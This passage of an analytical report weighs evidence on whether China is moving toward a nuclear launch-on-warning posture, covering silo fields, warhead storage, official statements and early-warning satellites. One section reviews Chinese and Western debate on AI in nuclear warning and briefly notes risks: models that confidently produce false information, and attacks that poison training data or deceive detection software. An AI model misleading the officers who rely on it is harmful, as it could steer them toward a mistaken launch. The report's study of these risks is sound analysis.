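China has developed nuclear capabilities before without deploying them, including a neutron bomb that it tested in 1988. The defence analyst Jonathan Ray, whose work Cheng discusses, explains this as a "technology reserve": China tries to match what its rivals can build, then decides whether to deploy it based on its wider strategic situation. American intelligence agencies worried for four decades that China would soon field an arsenal of tactical nuclear weapons, but it did not do so in that time.

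The comparison is limited because China did not deploy the neutron bomb, whereas its warning radars are operating and its silos are built. If China is holding anything back now, it is the procedure that sets who watches the screens, which crews stand ready with warheads, and what they do when a warning arrives. A government can change a procedure much faster than it can build a missile field.

Beijing could also get much of the deterrent value of launch-on-warning without adopting it, by keeping American planners unsure whether China would launch on warning, as the Reagan administration tried to do with Soviet planners. This would avoid the daily risk of a mistaken launch and an open dispute over no-first-use.

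American reports that China has practised launch-on-warning responses in exercises since 2017 are harder to reconcile with this view. One explanation is that any army rehearses its options, because an unrehearsed option would be of little use in a thirty-minute emergency. That is a reasonable explanation for a handful of drills. It would be less convincing if the same units practised the same sequence year after year with their real wartime equipment, but the US government has not published enough detail to show whether they do.

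### The official Chinese position

China's government has never announced a launch-on-warning posture. In November 2025 it issued a white paper on arms control, its first comprehensive statement on the subject since researchers found the silo fields. According to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026), the government repeated its no-first-use pledge and said it was improving strategic early warning, command and control, rapid response and the survivability of its forces. It said this was necessary because American nuclear and missile defence programmes posed "severe threats" to stability. Liang thinks the wording falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim about early warning counterstrike, and finds no official acknowledgement of the build-up in the white paper.

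Beijing gave more detail in April 2026, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), its national report to that treaty's review conference. The ministry described three conditions:

- In normal times, Chinese nuclear forces "maintain a moderate level of alert".
- Under a nuclear threat, the Central Military Commission orders a higher alert, to prepare for a counterstrike and to deter the enemy from attacking.
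- If the country "suffers a nuclear attack", China will strike back resolutely.

This looks most like ride-out retaliation, with readiness rising in a crisis, but it is vague on each point in dispute. Kristensen and colleagues write that "moderate" could mean that some units stand ready with warheads fitted, or that the warheads are stored nearby under the commission's control. "Suffers" could refer to the explosions or to the whole attack from the moment of launch. The ministry has stated no rule against firing between the enemy's launch and the explosions.

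Kristensen and colleagues call the passage generic and say that Beijing was reiterating it, so its appearance in 2026 is weak evidence that practice has stayed the same. Officials have barely acknowledged building hundreds of silos, so they would be unlikely to announce a new way of using them. The missile force's own newspaper has also used much less moderate language. According to Gorgoń, it began to equate peacetime duty with a wartime footing after the Communist Party's congress in late 2022, with slogans such as "missiles on the rack, on high alert". Slogans are meant to motivate troops and don't define an alert level, but these are hard to reconcile with a force that spends most of its time at rest.

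A scare in 2013 is a reason not to read too much into small changes in official wording. That year the government left its no-first-use pledge out of a defence white paper. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out that Xi had also omitted it from a speech to the missile force a few months earlier, and that officials had begun to say China "has adhered" to the policy instead of "is adhering". Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, replied that the paper had a new format and that its description of the missile force still matched the pledge. The policy did not change, and the white papers of 2019 and 2025 stated it explicitly again. Cheng suspects that Beijing has learned how closely Americans read these documents, so another omission would probably be deliberate.

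### Would launching before impact break no-first-use?

Beijing has not publicly settled whether launching on warning would be consistent with its no-first-use pledge. A 2013 Chinese military textbook says it would be, but the diplomat Fu Cong said in 2019 that it would not. The answer depends on what counts as using a nuclear weapon first and, even more, on whether the warning is true.

Suppose an enemy fires nuclear missiles with a thirty-minute flight time and China launches its own twenty minutes later. The enemy's warheads explode at minute 30. China's, if they also fly for half an hour, explode at about minute 50. The enemy launched first and caused the first nuclear explosion, so China comes second on either definition of use. The textbook's argument is good here, because someone who returns fire is not usually said to have shot first, even if the first bullet is still in the air.

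Now suppose that the incoming missiles carry conventional warheads. China's sensors cannot distinguish them from nuclear missiles, and its leaders assume they are nuclear. At minute 30 conventional explosions damage some Chinese bases, and at minute 50 China sets off the first nuclear explosions of the war. China has used nuclear weapons first, in reply to a real attack. This launch would not meet the textbook's condition, which was proof that the enemy had fired nuclear missiles, but the leaders would learn that the proof was missing only after launching. Some Chinese officials might not see even this as a clear breach of the country's no-first-use pledge. According to Kristensen and colleagues, officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to answer a conventional attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons.

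If China launched on a false alarm, it could not recall the missiles, and it would start a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating. Such a launch would not be an accident in the usual sense, because the leadership would have authorised it and the missiles would have worked as intended. That weakens the argument that it would not break China's no-first-use pledge because the pledge covers only deliberate acts. The foreign ministry's 2026 report says that strict rules and technical safeguards prevent any "unauthorized or accidental launch", but those safeguards are not aimed at a launch that the leadership authorises on a false warning.

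A country that rides out an attack before retaliating can still make serious mistakes, such as blaming the wrong country, but it avoids launching on a false warning. Under a launch-on-warning posture, keeping the no-first-use pledge depends on the quality of the sensors and the judgement of the people reading them, and a pledge that applies "under any circumstances" makes no exception for a faulty warning. Fu therefore has the better argument about the policy as a whole, even though the textbook may be right about a single launch in response to a genuine nuclear attack.

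It is less clear what the dispute implies about China's plans. Beijing has put considerable diplomatic effort into promoting no-first-use. It sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty in 1994, proposed talks on a treaty or joint statement in 2024, and regularly points out that none of the four has made the same promise. If it openly declared a launch-on-warning posture, critics could quote Fu against his own government. Beijing therefore has reason not to adopt the posture, and to keep quiet if it does.

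There is also domestic pressure in the other direction. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired major general who supports the pledge, reports that its Chinese critics think it would leave the country "in a very passive position" in a conflict over Taiwan. Rocket Force engineers have used the word "passive" to describe having to absorb a nuclear strike before retaliating. Launch-on-warning could appeal to leaders as a compromise because it would address part of that complaint while formally keeping the pledge. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms will become more likely if all the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read this as an indirect criticism of China's own early warning counterstrike posture, which would suggest that at least one well-connected Chinese analyst takes that posture seriously.

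### What evidence would change the doubters' minds

Logan and Saunders already accept that China has the sensors, missiles and command system, so another satellite or another rapid salvo from training silos should do little to change their view. Proof that China keeps nuclear warheads on a large number of silo missiles in peacetime would matter far more. It would be evidence that the leadership had accepted the weaker control that launch-on-warning requires, though a general push for readiness could also explain it.

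Evidence about decisions would be better still. One example would be an exercise in which the Central Military Commission, or officers standing in for it, received a simulated warning and ordered silo crews to fire before impact. Another would be a rule that set out how much proof leaders need before ordering a launch. Richter and Tom suggest looking for signs that Chinese warning centres assess infrared and radar data separately, and for more discussion of false alarms among political leaders. They propose these as signs of safeguards, but they would also be some evidence of a posture, because a government is more likely to write detailed safeguards if it seriously expects to launch on warning. An official statement withdrawing Fu's 2019 position would also carry weight, since it would make Chinese diplomats' work harder.

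A serious crisis might reveal more than years of peacetime observation. If warheads began moving toward the silo fields after Beijing raised the alert, outsiders would have good evidence that the silos had not been ready before and that China planned to ready them only in a crisis. If nothing moved, they would still not know whether the warheads were already in place or China was planning to wait.

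## Three views of what AI does to nuclear warning

Whether or not China adopts launch-on-warning, its officers will need software to interpret data from their new sensors. Analysts disagree about how using machine learning for this would affect nuclear warning. Optimists think it will give leaders better information and more time. Critics expect faster-moving crises, misplaced trust in machines and retaliatory forces that are easier to find. Sceptics think it will change little, at least for nuclear weapons.

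Two English-language reviews cover much of the Chinese debate. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) contains translated passages from dozens of Chinese articles. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared three countries in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). She used official documents where they existed, and technical, media and industry reports where governments had said little. She found that Washington publishes the most on AI and nuclear weapons, with Beijing "a distant second". She lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that use AI, but outsiders know little about what the software does in them.

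### Better information and more time

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing made an early version of the optimistic case in a 2018 report, which Saalman summarises. They argued that nuclear powers that distrust one another have to guess at each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance gives their leaders more credible information. For example, if American bombers took off during a crisis over Taiwan and Chinese analysts could establish within hours that the American missile submarines were still in port and other bases were quiet, they would have some reason to treat the flight as a show of force. This benefit concerns pre-launch warning.

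A second argument is that AI can help detect launches. According to Richter and Tom, several Chinese analysts, including Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in a 2022 article, think it can improve the data from early-warning sensors, help tell real attacks from false alarms, and give leaders more time. Officers receive more data than they can read in a few minutes, so software would screen it and pass on only what looked like a launch.

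Zhang and Du may not be the source of this argument. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, from June 2025, lists the same benefits but cites a 2021 article in a Chinese journal, the Journal of Intelligence, for them. The Jamestown piece cites Zhang and Du in a passage on how drone swarms could threaten China's nuclear forces.

In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University also argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgements. Like Chen and Zhu, Zhang expected AI to help check compliance with arms control agreements.

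Saalman (2019) concluded in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection of essays from a workshop in Beijing, that AI attracts states with weaker early warning and smaller arsenals. Some of the East Asian experts thought that machines applying objective criteria could avoid human error. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, new technology might steady China by giving it more confidence in its nuclear command system, though untested technology could also add to the risk of miscalculation. More confidence could help because a government that trusts its system to catch a real attack has less reason to act on a doubtful signal.

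American officers have made similar claims. As head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton said AI could automate data collection and speed up processing, according to War on the Rocks. These claims rest on what the software should be able to do, and nobody outside the Chinese military can check them against the record of a Chinese warning system.

### Faster crises, misplaced trust and exposed missiles

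Despite their optimism, Chen and Zhu argued in the same 2018 report that AI is dangerous if it makes a country's leaders doubt their ability to retaliate, even if it doesn't destroy that ability. They wrote that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile launchers. Leaders with such doubts would feel more pressure to strike first, and an arms race could push governments into deploying unsafe AI. A country might eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

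Zhang Dongdong's 2022 article, in a passage translated by Su and Yuan, warns that machine learning could weaken nuclear states' confidence that their forces would survive a first strike. Some countries would then want the ability to strike first even if they did not intend to use it.

These authors' positions are consistent, because a country is reassured by its own reconnaissance and alarmed by an opponent's, and China expects to be in both positions. Chen and Zhu suggested that a defender could harden its silos, deceive the other side's software or attack its detection equipment, but they also saw that such measures could deepen the rivalry and make misjudgement more likely. For instance, attacking an opponent's sensors in a crisis could easily look like the first move of a war.

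Western critics have connected this fear to launch-on-warning. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a state that fears being left behind in AI may automate more of its nuclear forces, diversify them, or adopt a posture such as launch-on-warning. By this reasoning, American AI could make a mistaken Chinese launch more likely even if China used no AI in its own warning system. Chinese analysts also describe other responses. According to a March 2025 publication from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, cited in the Jamestown Foundation article, the expected response to American AI is missiles that are more mobile and better able to get through defences.

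The critics also worry about how people will treat a machine's assessment, but they disagree about which mistake people will make. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, AI may give leaders false confidence in their information. The US and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a wrong assessment could mislead those people before they decide. Advanced AI models can also confidently produce false information, according to the War on the Rocks article. That danger is clearest where a language model summarises reports for a commander. A detector that scores infrared signals makes different kinds of errors, though an officer may trust its score just as much.

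Several Chinese writers expect people to trust AI too little. Wu Xiaolong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people are unlikely to believe an AI system's instruction if the system can't explain it. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance whom Saalman cites, argued in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would lead people to doubt its decisions in an emergency. An officer who trusts the system too little may dismiss a real attack, or check its answer for so long that the time saved is lost, while one who trusts it too much may pass on a false alarm. Neither has a quick way to find out why the system reached its conclusion.

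Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that some of the risks are inherent in how machine learning works. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing argued more specifically in 2021 that people find it hard to step in and stop a false alarm once early warning is "intelligent". They still thought the major nuclear powers had no choice but to use AI in nuclear intelligence.

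An opponent could also attack the software through its data, either by corrupting the examples a model learns from or by learning how the model weighs information and then hiding or displaying equipment accordingly. Chinese writers cited in the Jamestown Foundation article also worry that someone could leak deepfakes, fabricated video or audio of a country's leaders, to another country's intelligence service. A convincing fake of an American president ordering an attack might influence how Chinese officers interpret an ambiguous sensor report minutes later.

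Speed adds to each of these problems. Saalman uses "strategic time pressure" to describe how faster battlefield decisions push commanders to hand more work to machines. If both sides do this, each side's faster decisions may take away the time that the other's software was supposed to save.

### Why AI might change little

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong made the main Chinese case for scepticism in 2020. In Su and Yuan's translation, they argue that AI will mostly affect conventional war, because it cannot fundamentally change the ability of American, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons to survive an attack and get through missile defences. Another 2020 article in the same journal, cited in the Jamestown Foundation article, argues on physical grounds that drones with conventional explosives are poor weapons against reinforced silos and would struggle to search mountain caves for missile trucks or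 whole oceans for submarines.

Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting similarly concluded in 2022 that AI would give no major power a motive to attack first or change its nuclear strategy. They argued that data was scarce and hard to analyse, and that enough weapons would survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable losses.

Parts of this case are out of date. Software for analysing data has improved greatly since 2022, but the shortage of relevant data is harder to fix because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Jia and Wang also wrote before outside researchers found China's three new silo fields. Finding a silo doesn't require AI, and a nuclear warhead can destroy a silo that would withstand a drone.

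The Chinese sceptics also address only one of the critics' fears, that AI will help an enemy disarm China. In the same article, Cai and Dai warn that tampered data could cause misjudgements and that AI reconnaissance could shorten decision time in a crisis. Having forces that can survive a first strike protects against a false alarm only if leaders are willing to wait to see whether warheads land before they retaliate.

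Another argument for the sceptical conclusion starts from the limits of any warning system. Software cannot slow a missile, and at best it saves the minutes officers would have spent on analysis and reporting. It also cannot recover information that a sensor never collected, such as whether a warhead is nuclear. Some of the time pressure has little to do with AI. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* attributes the shrinking time for checking an alert partly to Russia's fast, manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles and its anti-satellite weapons.

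Political choices may matter more than software or sensors. Saalman describes AI as mostly enhancing systems states already have, and thinks the harder problem is how governments signal their intentions. Su and Yuan think the Communist Party's tight control over the military could offset some of the risks. Lin recommends judging the risks of AI within a country's broader nuclear posture, which is useful here because the same detector would be much less dangerous in a country that used it to scatter missile trucks than in one that used it to decide whether to fire.

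### What 904 technical writings can show

The best-known evidence on how Chinese engineers think about these errors is Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), which predates most of this debate. It presents what she called a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings from universities, state companies and military institutes, including the China Electronics Technology Group, the National Defense University, a school for armoured forces and a fibre-optics laboratory. Most of the research methodically examined how AI and autonomy could improve existing military equipment.

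According to Richter and Tom, Lora Saalman's main finding was that the writers she studied, unlike American military analysts, were chiefly concerned with solving the problem of false negatives, or missed attacks. Saalman used the term to mean more than a satellite failing to notice a launch. In the EastWest Institute interview *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy* (2018), she explained it as a failure to anticipate an incoming attack and respond quickly enough, including the fear that a rival's new technology would catch China off guard. She added that Chinese planners also recognised the danger of false alarms, especially from false information entering their systems.

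The finding makes sense for a country that long had a small arsenal and feared losing it in a first strike. It is weaker evidence about nuclear warning, because several of the institutions Saalman names work on tanks, tactical weapons or communications. An engineer designing tactical missile guidance naturally worries about missing the target. The balance of topics in such a survey also depends on the researcher's choice of journals and search terms. Chinese specialists have since published studies devoted to suppressing false alarms in warning satellites.

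Engineers do not decide when China would launch. The EastWest Institute's *Lora Saalman Speaks at Fudan University* reports that Saalman noticed the technical journals said little about human control, but technical papers seldom discuss who should give orders. In the 2018 interview she called the extent to which China would use AI in nuclear command "opaque at best". A survey like hers can show which problems attract research. If engineers set detectors mainly to avoid missing an attack, the equipment could raise more false alarms, whatever the leadership's policy is. Outsiders would need to see how the military tests and sets its systems to know whether that has happened.

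The wider Chinese literature is also limited as evidence. Su and Yuan found that Chinese writers mostly discuss other countries' nuclear AI and often follow Western research closely. Two military analysts they quote drew on a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. A Chinese author and an American author who give the same warning may therefore both have taken it from the same few articles.

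### The facts in dispute

The optimists, critics and sceptics disagree partly about values, such as how much risk of a mistaken launch is tolerable in return for a stronger deterrent. But much of their disagreement turns on questions of fact:

- **Can machine learning reduce false alarms without missing more real attacks?** The optimists need it to do so in conditions that its training examples did not cover, including a deliberate attempt at deception.
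- **Who gets the minutes that faster software saves?** They help only if they reach the leader and the opponent's weapons or tactics do not take them away again.
- **Can AI find mobile launchers quickly enough for an enemy to destroy them?** The critics' fear of a disarming strike depends heavily on this, and the Chinese sceptics think the answer is no.
- **How do officers respond to a machine's assessment under pressure?** They might accept it too readily, ignore it, or check it against a separate sensor.
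- **What does China do with a confirmed warning?** The cost of a software error depends on whether China scatters its launchers or fires its missiles.

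## Are the silo missiles ready to launch within minutes?

China's leaders can respond to a confirmed warning before impact only if some of their missiles can launch within minutes. For a silo missile, the lid must open, the missile must need no fuelling before launch, a nuclear warhead must already be on it, and a crew must be on duty. There is good public evidence that China has built the silos and a suitable missile. There is fair evidence, nearly all of it from American intelligence, that it has loaded missiles into about a third of the silos. Evidence about the warheads is much weaker, and public estimates suggest that only a few dozen are on missiles across the whole Chinese force.

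### The silos and the missile built for them

Most of the silos are in three fields in China's northern deserts, which Kristensen and colleagues have surveyed in satellite images.

| Field | Location | Silos | Area (square km) | Underground sites found nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Gansu province | 120 | About 1,110 | One, still under construction in March 2026 |
| Hami | Eastern Xinjiang | 110 | About 1,030 | Two, finished in 2022 and 2023 |
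| Yulin | West of Ordos, Inner Mongolia | 90 | About 830 | None |

The silos in each field are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to aim at each one separately. China is also building 30 silos for an older liquid-fuelled missile, the DF-5, in three mountainous areas further east, which will raise the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48. A handful of the new silos may be finished.

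How quickly a missile can launch depends heavily on its fuel. Solid-fuel missiles leave the factory with their propellant inside, so crews have nothing to load before firing. The DF-5's liquid propellants are corrosive, so Chinese crews have traditionally pumped them in shortly before launch, which would take up most or all of a thirty-minute warning. Liquid-fuel missiles can still launch quickly if they are kept fuelled. The United States kept its Titan II missiles fuelled in their silos for more than two decades, and China could do the same with its new DF-5s. But the 320 northern silos are much better candidates for launch-on-warning.

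A silo also saves time because the missile already stands upright, with power and communication lines connected. The crew of a mobile launcher may first have to drive to a firing position and raise the missile. But silos are easy to find. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) recounts how Hans Kristensen used a short video from Chinese state media to locate a missile training area, where builders had covered new silos with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts in winter. Within a month, Korda and other researchers had searched for similar domes elsewhere and found all three silo fields. Since private researchers could find the silos, a nuclear-armed opponent certainly knows where they are.

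The missile for these silos is probably the DF-31B, which carries one warhead. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed a vehicle marked "DF-31BJ". The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo. A year earlier, a DF-31B fired from a road-mobile launcher flew about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, according to the Department of War, so the design seems to work at long range.

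### Has China loaded more than 100 silos?

In 2023 the Pentagon judged that China had loaded "at least some" missiles into the silos, according to Kristensen and Korda's chapter *Chinese nuclear forces* in SIPRI's 2024 yearbook. By December 2025 the Pentagon thought China had likely loaded "more than 100", but it did not explain how it reached that figure or how many were in each silo field.

Kristensen and colleagues, of the Federation of American Scientists, examined several types of satellite imagery from several commercial companies and saw no signs of widespread missile loading at any of the three silo fields. They add that such loading may have happened without commercial satellites detecting it.

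Both could easily be right. Building a silo takes many months, so satellites can photograph the work many times, but loading one takes much less time. According to Korda, some companies now sell pictures detailed enough to show people, and others photograph the whole globe every day in somewhat less detail. If a crew could bring out a missile, load it and close the lid between two daily pictures, the silo would look the same in both.

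Radar satellites help because analysts can compare two images to see where something has disturbed the ground. Korda gives the example of a road into a facility that had changed between two dates, possibly because of construction or heavy vehicles. This ambiguity is a serious problem at all three silo fields, where building work continues and heavy vehicles could be there for many reasons besides delivering missiles. Once a silo's lid is closed, neither kind of image can show whether there is a missile underneath.

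The US government has other sources, including its own spy satellites and intercepted communications, so it may have evidence that the Federation could not get.

The Pentagon's missile count is consistent with its claim. It estimates that China has 400 intercontinental missiles and 550 launchers for them. Kristensen and colleagues count about 150 operational launchers outside the three new fields. If each of those has one missile, about 250 are left for the new silos, spares and test flights, more than enough to fill 100 silos. By the same figures, at least 150 launchers have no missile, so much of the new fields is probably still empty. But the 400 is also the Pentagon's estimate, so this comparison only shows that its numbers agree with one another.

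China might also be hiding the loading of missiles. An attacker that can't tell full silos from empty ones has to aim at all of them, so 220 empty silos would help protect 100 full ones. That is a sensible motive for secrecy, but secrecy could explain any lack of evidence, so it shouldn't count for much in favour of the claim.

On balance, the Pentagon's figure is believable, though nobody outside government has confirmed it. It is only modest evidence that the missiles are ready to launch within minutes. A missile must be in its silo to launch on warning, but China could also store missiles there for months without warheads.

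### Faulty lids and the December 2024 salvo

A loaded silo may not be able to launch its missile. In January 2024, Bloomberg reported a US intelligence finding that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that would prevent an effective launch. That April and May, Kristensen and colleagues saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles beneath them, but they would have kept out the weather while workers repaired or replaced the lids. Crews may have covered the other silos at Yumen too, since the researchers could check only on days when a commercial satellite took a usable picture.

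Loading alone is a poor measure of a silo's readiness. The Pentagon began reporting loaded silos in 2023, when some of them may have had lids that would have stopped their missiles from launching. In 2024 it concluded that China's corruption investigation had probably led the Rocket Force to repair the silos, which would have made them readier.

The episode makes American intelligence about the silos seem somewhat more credible. The covers appeared a few months after the Bloomberg report, as one would expect if the report was true. The confirmation isn't fully independent, though, because Kristensen and colleagues had the report in mind when they interpreted the covers.

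The Department of War's account of the December 2024 salvo from a training centre suggests that the Rocket Force could by then at least fire several silo missiles in quick succession. War on the Rocks had already interpreted the smaller launch of September 2023 as a sign that at least some of the new silo units would adopt launch-on-warning.

It is not entirely clear which missile China tested in 2023. Erickson (2024), in *Department of Defense Just Released 2024 China Military Power Report*, calls it both the CSS-10 Mod 3 and the DF-31AG, which Kristensen and colleagues treat as different missiles. They think CSS-10 Mod 3 is very likely the American name for the DF-31B. If they are right and the missile was a CSS-10 Mod 3, China was testing the type it probably intends for the new silo fields.

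Unlike a single launch, a salvo can test whether several missiles, silos and crews all work on the same day. But the crews presumably knew the date in advance and had time to check everything. The department did not give the number of missiles, the interval between launches or how much notice the crews had. Of these details, the notice matters most for launch-on-warning, because a crew that can fire quickly after a week of preparation may not be able to do so on an ordinary night. The salvo is good evidence that China can fire silo missiles quickly once they are ready, but very weak evidence about how many are ready at any given time.

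### New construction around the silos

The Reuters report *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, May 2026) described a large amount of previously unreported construction near the silos. Satellite images show more than 80 pads that mobile missile launchers or air-defence batteries could use, along with bunkers and communications sites. There are also two octagon-shaped military facilities in Xinjiang. Three security analysts who assessed the images for Reuters thought some of the sites might be for electronic warfare, satellite communications or command. Alexander Neill, of the Pacific Forum think tank, said the work covered "thousands of square kilometers of desert beyond the silo fields".

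Some scholars told Reuters that the complex appeared designed to ensure that an American first strike could not reliably prevent China from retaliating. That purpose fits a plan to retaliate after absorbing a strike at least as well as it fits launch-on-warning. A government that planned to empty its silos within half an hour of a warning would have less need for bunkers, or for places where mobile launchers could fire later. Better communications would be useful under either plan, because an order to launch on warning has to reach the silos within minutes, and an order to retaliate later has to get through a network damaged by nuclear explosions.

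If the pads are for mobile launchers, they suggest that China is not relying on early launch alone. If they are for air-defence batteries, they might protect the silos from conventional weapons and make Chinese leaders slightly less worried about losing them. An empty pad could suit either, so analysts may not be able to tell which until vehicles arrive. In both cases the construction shows that China is investing heavily in protecting the force, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence that silo missiles can launch within minutes.

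### Where the warheads are

Kristensen and colleagues think China still keeps nearly all its warheads separate from their launchers, in regional storage sites and the central tunnel complex. But research they cite suggests that brigades at the new silo fields would themselves fit the warheads on site, whereas other brigades depend on their base to do this.

Tunnels near two of the fields could hold warheads. At Hami, builders finished an underground complex with three entrances in late 2022 and another with five in 2023. At Yumen, tunnelling began in early 2025 next to what Kristensen and colleagues believe is the field's headquarters, and two entrances had been made by March 2026. Warheads stored in the desert would need protection from extreme heat, dust storms and floods, which tunnels could provide.

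The blog post *CMPR 2024 Thoughts* (Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, 2024) goes further, claiming that underground warhead storage is visible at all the silo fields and is evidence that much of China's nuclear force is on a much higher alert. But Kristensen and colleagues have found no underground site near Yulin, and at the other two fields satellites can show the entrances but not what is inside.

The post also points to a weakness in the old arrangement that would justify local storage even if China had no interest in launch-on-warning. American missile strikes on the trains and supporting facilities that moved the warheads could have badly disrupted the readiness of most of China's nuclear force. Warheads already stored at the silo fields would not have to make that journey during a war.

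Storing warheads locally would let China arm its silos faster in a crisis, but not fast enough to wait until an enemy had fired. Suppose Yumen had ten teams and each could fit one warhead in half a day. Arming all 120 silos would take six days. The real figures are not public, but no realistic number of teams could arm them all during a missile's flight. To launch on warning, China would have to fit the warheads beforehand, either permanently or when leaders saw a crisis coming.

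The best-known estimate of how many warheads China has already fitted to launchers is about 24. Cheng cites it as SIPRI's 2024 assessment of the number "deployed", but the SIPRI yearbook chapter was much more tentative. In it, Kristensen and Korda wrote that as of January 2024 China "might have started mating" a small number of warheads with their launchers, "possibly around 24". They based the figure on one missile brigade and one fully loaded submarine, which carries 12 missiles, rather than on a count of observed warheads. They did not tie it to the silo fields.

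Their reasons for thinking China had begun fitting warheads also included its new silos and its possible development of launch-on-warning. Using the estimate of 24 as evidence of launch-on-warning is therefore circular. Cheng avoids this because she uses the estimate only in weighing whether China is abandoning no-first-use.

In *World nuclear forces*, part of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) raised their estimate slightly, to "perhaps up to 34" deployed Chinese warheads in January 2026, out of a total of about 620. They relied partly on Pentagon indications that a few mobile battalions may carry warheads during peacetime exercises, and partly on what US officials had told them privately about submarines. They think some silo missiles might also receive warheads during exercises, but nobody has confirmed this. Worldwide, they estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on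 high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

A table in *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the latest estimate by Kristensen and colleagues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives a much larger figure of about 150 warheads for the 320 northern silos. This figure counts warheads that the researchers think China has produced for the silo missiles, and most or all of them may be in storage rather than on the missiles. The forces the researchers could observe did not account for the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads, so they assigned the difference to the new silos. If the Pentagon's total is too high, the 150 is probably too high as well.

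The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, with many at higher readiness. That may prove right, although the Pentagon also reports that production slowed in 2024.

Public estimates currently leave few warheads for the silos. If one submarine at sea carries 12 of the 34 warheads, about 22 remain for all of China's land-based missiles and bombers. Even if all 22 were on silo missiles, which none of these researchers suggests, nearly four in five of the roughly 100 loaded silos would hold a missile without a warhead.

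## China's early-warning network and the minutes it leaves

If China's infrared satellites provide warning as quickly as reported, Chinese leaders would have roughly 19 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack by missiles based in the United States, and about four minutes if the missiles came from a submarine in the western Pacific. Waiting for radar to confirm an attack from the United States would reduce the 19 minutes to one or two.

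These are rough figures. China publishes very little about its warning system, so several of the inputs are assumptions.

### Satellites with a communications label

China says the satellites test communications technology, and their official name, *Tongxin Jishu Shiyan* (TJS), means "communications technology test". The ones that seem to watch for missiles are also known as Huoyan-1, or "fire eye". Cheng thinks the name probably refers to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, whose fiery eyes could tell good from evil.

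The TJS label covers several kinds of satellite, so the number of TJS launches can't be used as a count of early-warning satellites. Western analysts suspect that some TJS satellites collect signals intelligence and others inspect foreign satellites, according to ISS Tracker's *China launches new TJS satellite, commercial Kinetica-1 lofts 9 spacecraft*.

Estimates of how many early-warning satellites China has range from three to five, and much of the difference comes from the age of their data. Gorgoń notes that the Pentagon credited China with at least one in 2019 and at least three by 2022. In December 2025 Cheng still gave three (TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6), but she cites an article from 2023. That month the Department of War reported that China had probably added two more in 2024 and early 2025, from which Kristensen and colleagues infer a likely total of five. Five is the better estimate,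 although the department says only that the newest two "likely" carry infrared sensors.

China has kept launching TJS satellites since then. Nine flew in 2025, according to OutRocket's *TJSW-24* (2026), and the first of 2026 launched toward geostationary orbit on 26 May. In June, TJS-25 went up on a Long March 5, which can lift more than twice as much as the rocket used for most of the series. SpaceNews' *Long March 5 launches classified satellite, Zhuque-2E lofts direct-to-device test sats* infers that TJS-25 is unusually heavy. TJS-26A followed on 23 June, according to *Informational reference regarding the launch of the TJSW-26A spacecraft* (2026) from Ukraine's National Space Facilities Control and Test Center. OutRocket's *TJS-27A-B* (2026) records the launch of a pair into low orbit at the end of July.

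Nobody appears to have publicly identified any of the 2026 satellites as a Huoyan-1. The low-orbit pair are poor candidates, because a satellite that close to the Earth covers only a small part of it at a time. TJS-25 could equally be carrying a large infrared telescope or a large antenna for intercepting radio signals.

The satellites' positions probably matter more than whether there are three or five. Gorgoń places them over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific. The American missile fields in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming are on the far side of the planet from the first two. A geostationary satellite can see those fields only from near the International Date Line or east of it, and from the date line they are at the edge of its view. So only the Pacific position could give prompt warning of a launch from the American silos. The western Pacific is much better covered,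 because satellites over the South China Sea and the Pacific can both see it.

China may be closing the gap. According to ISS Tracker, TJS-13 and TJS-21 went into highly elliptical orbits, which can keep a satellite high above the far north for hours at a time. From there, a satellite could see launches from American missile fields and follow the missiles towards the Arctic. If both satellites carry infrared sensors, they could take turns watching, and China's coverage of the United States would be far better than the usual satellite counts suggest. But the same orbits suit communications and signals intelligence.

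### Radars that cannot see past the horizon

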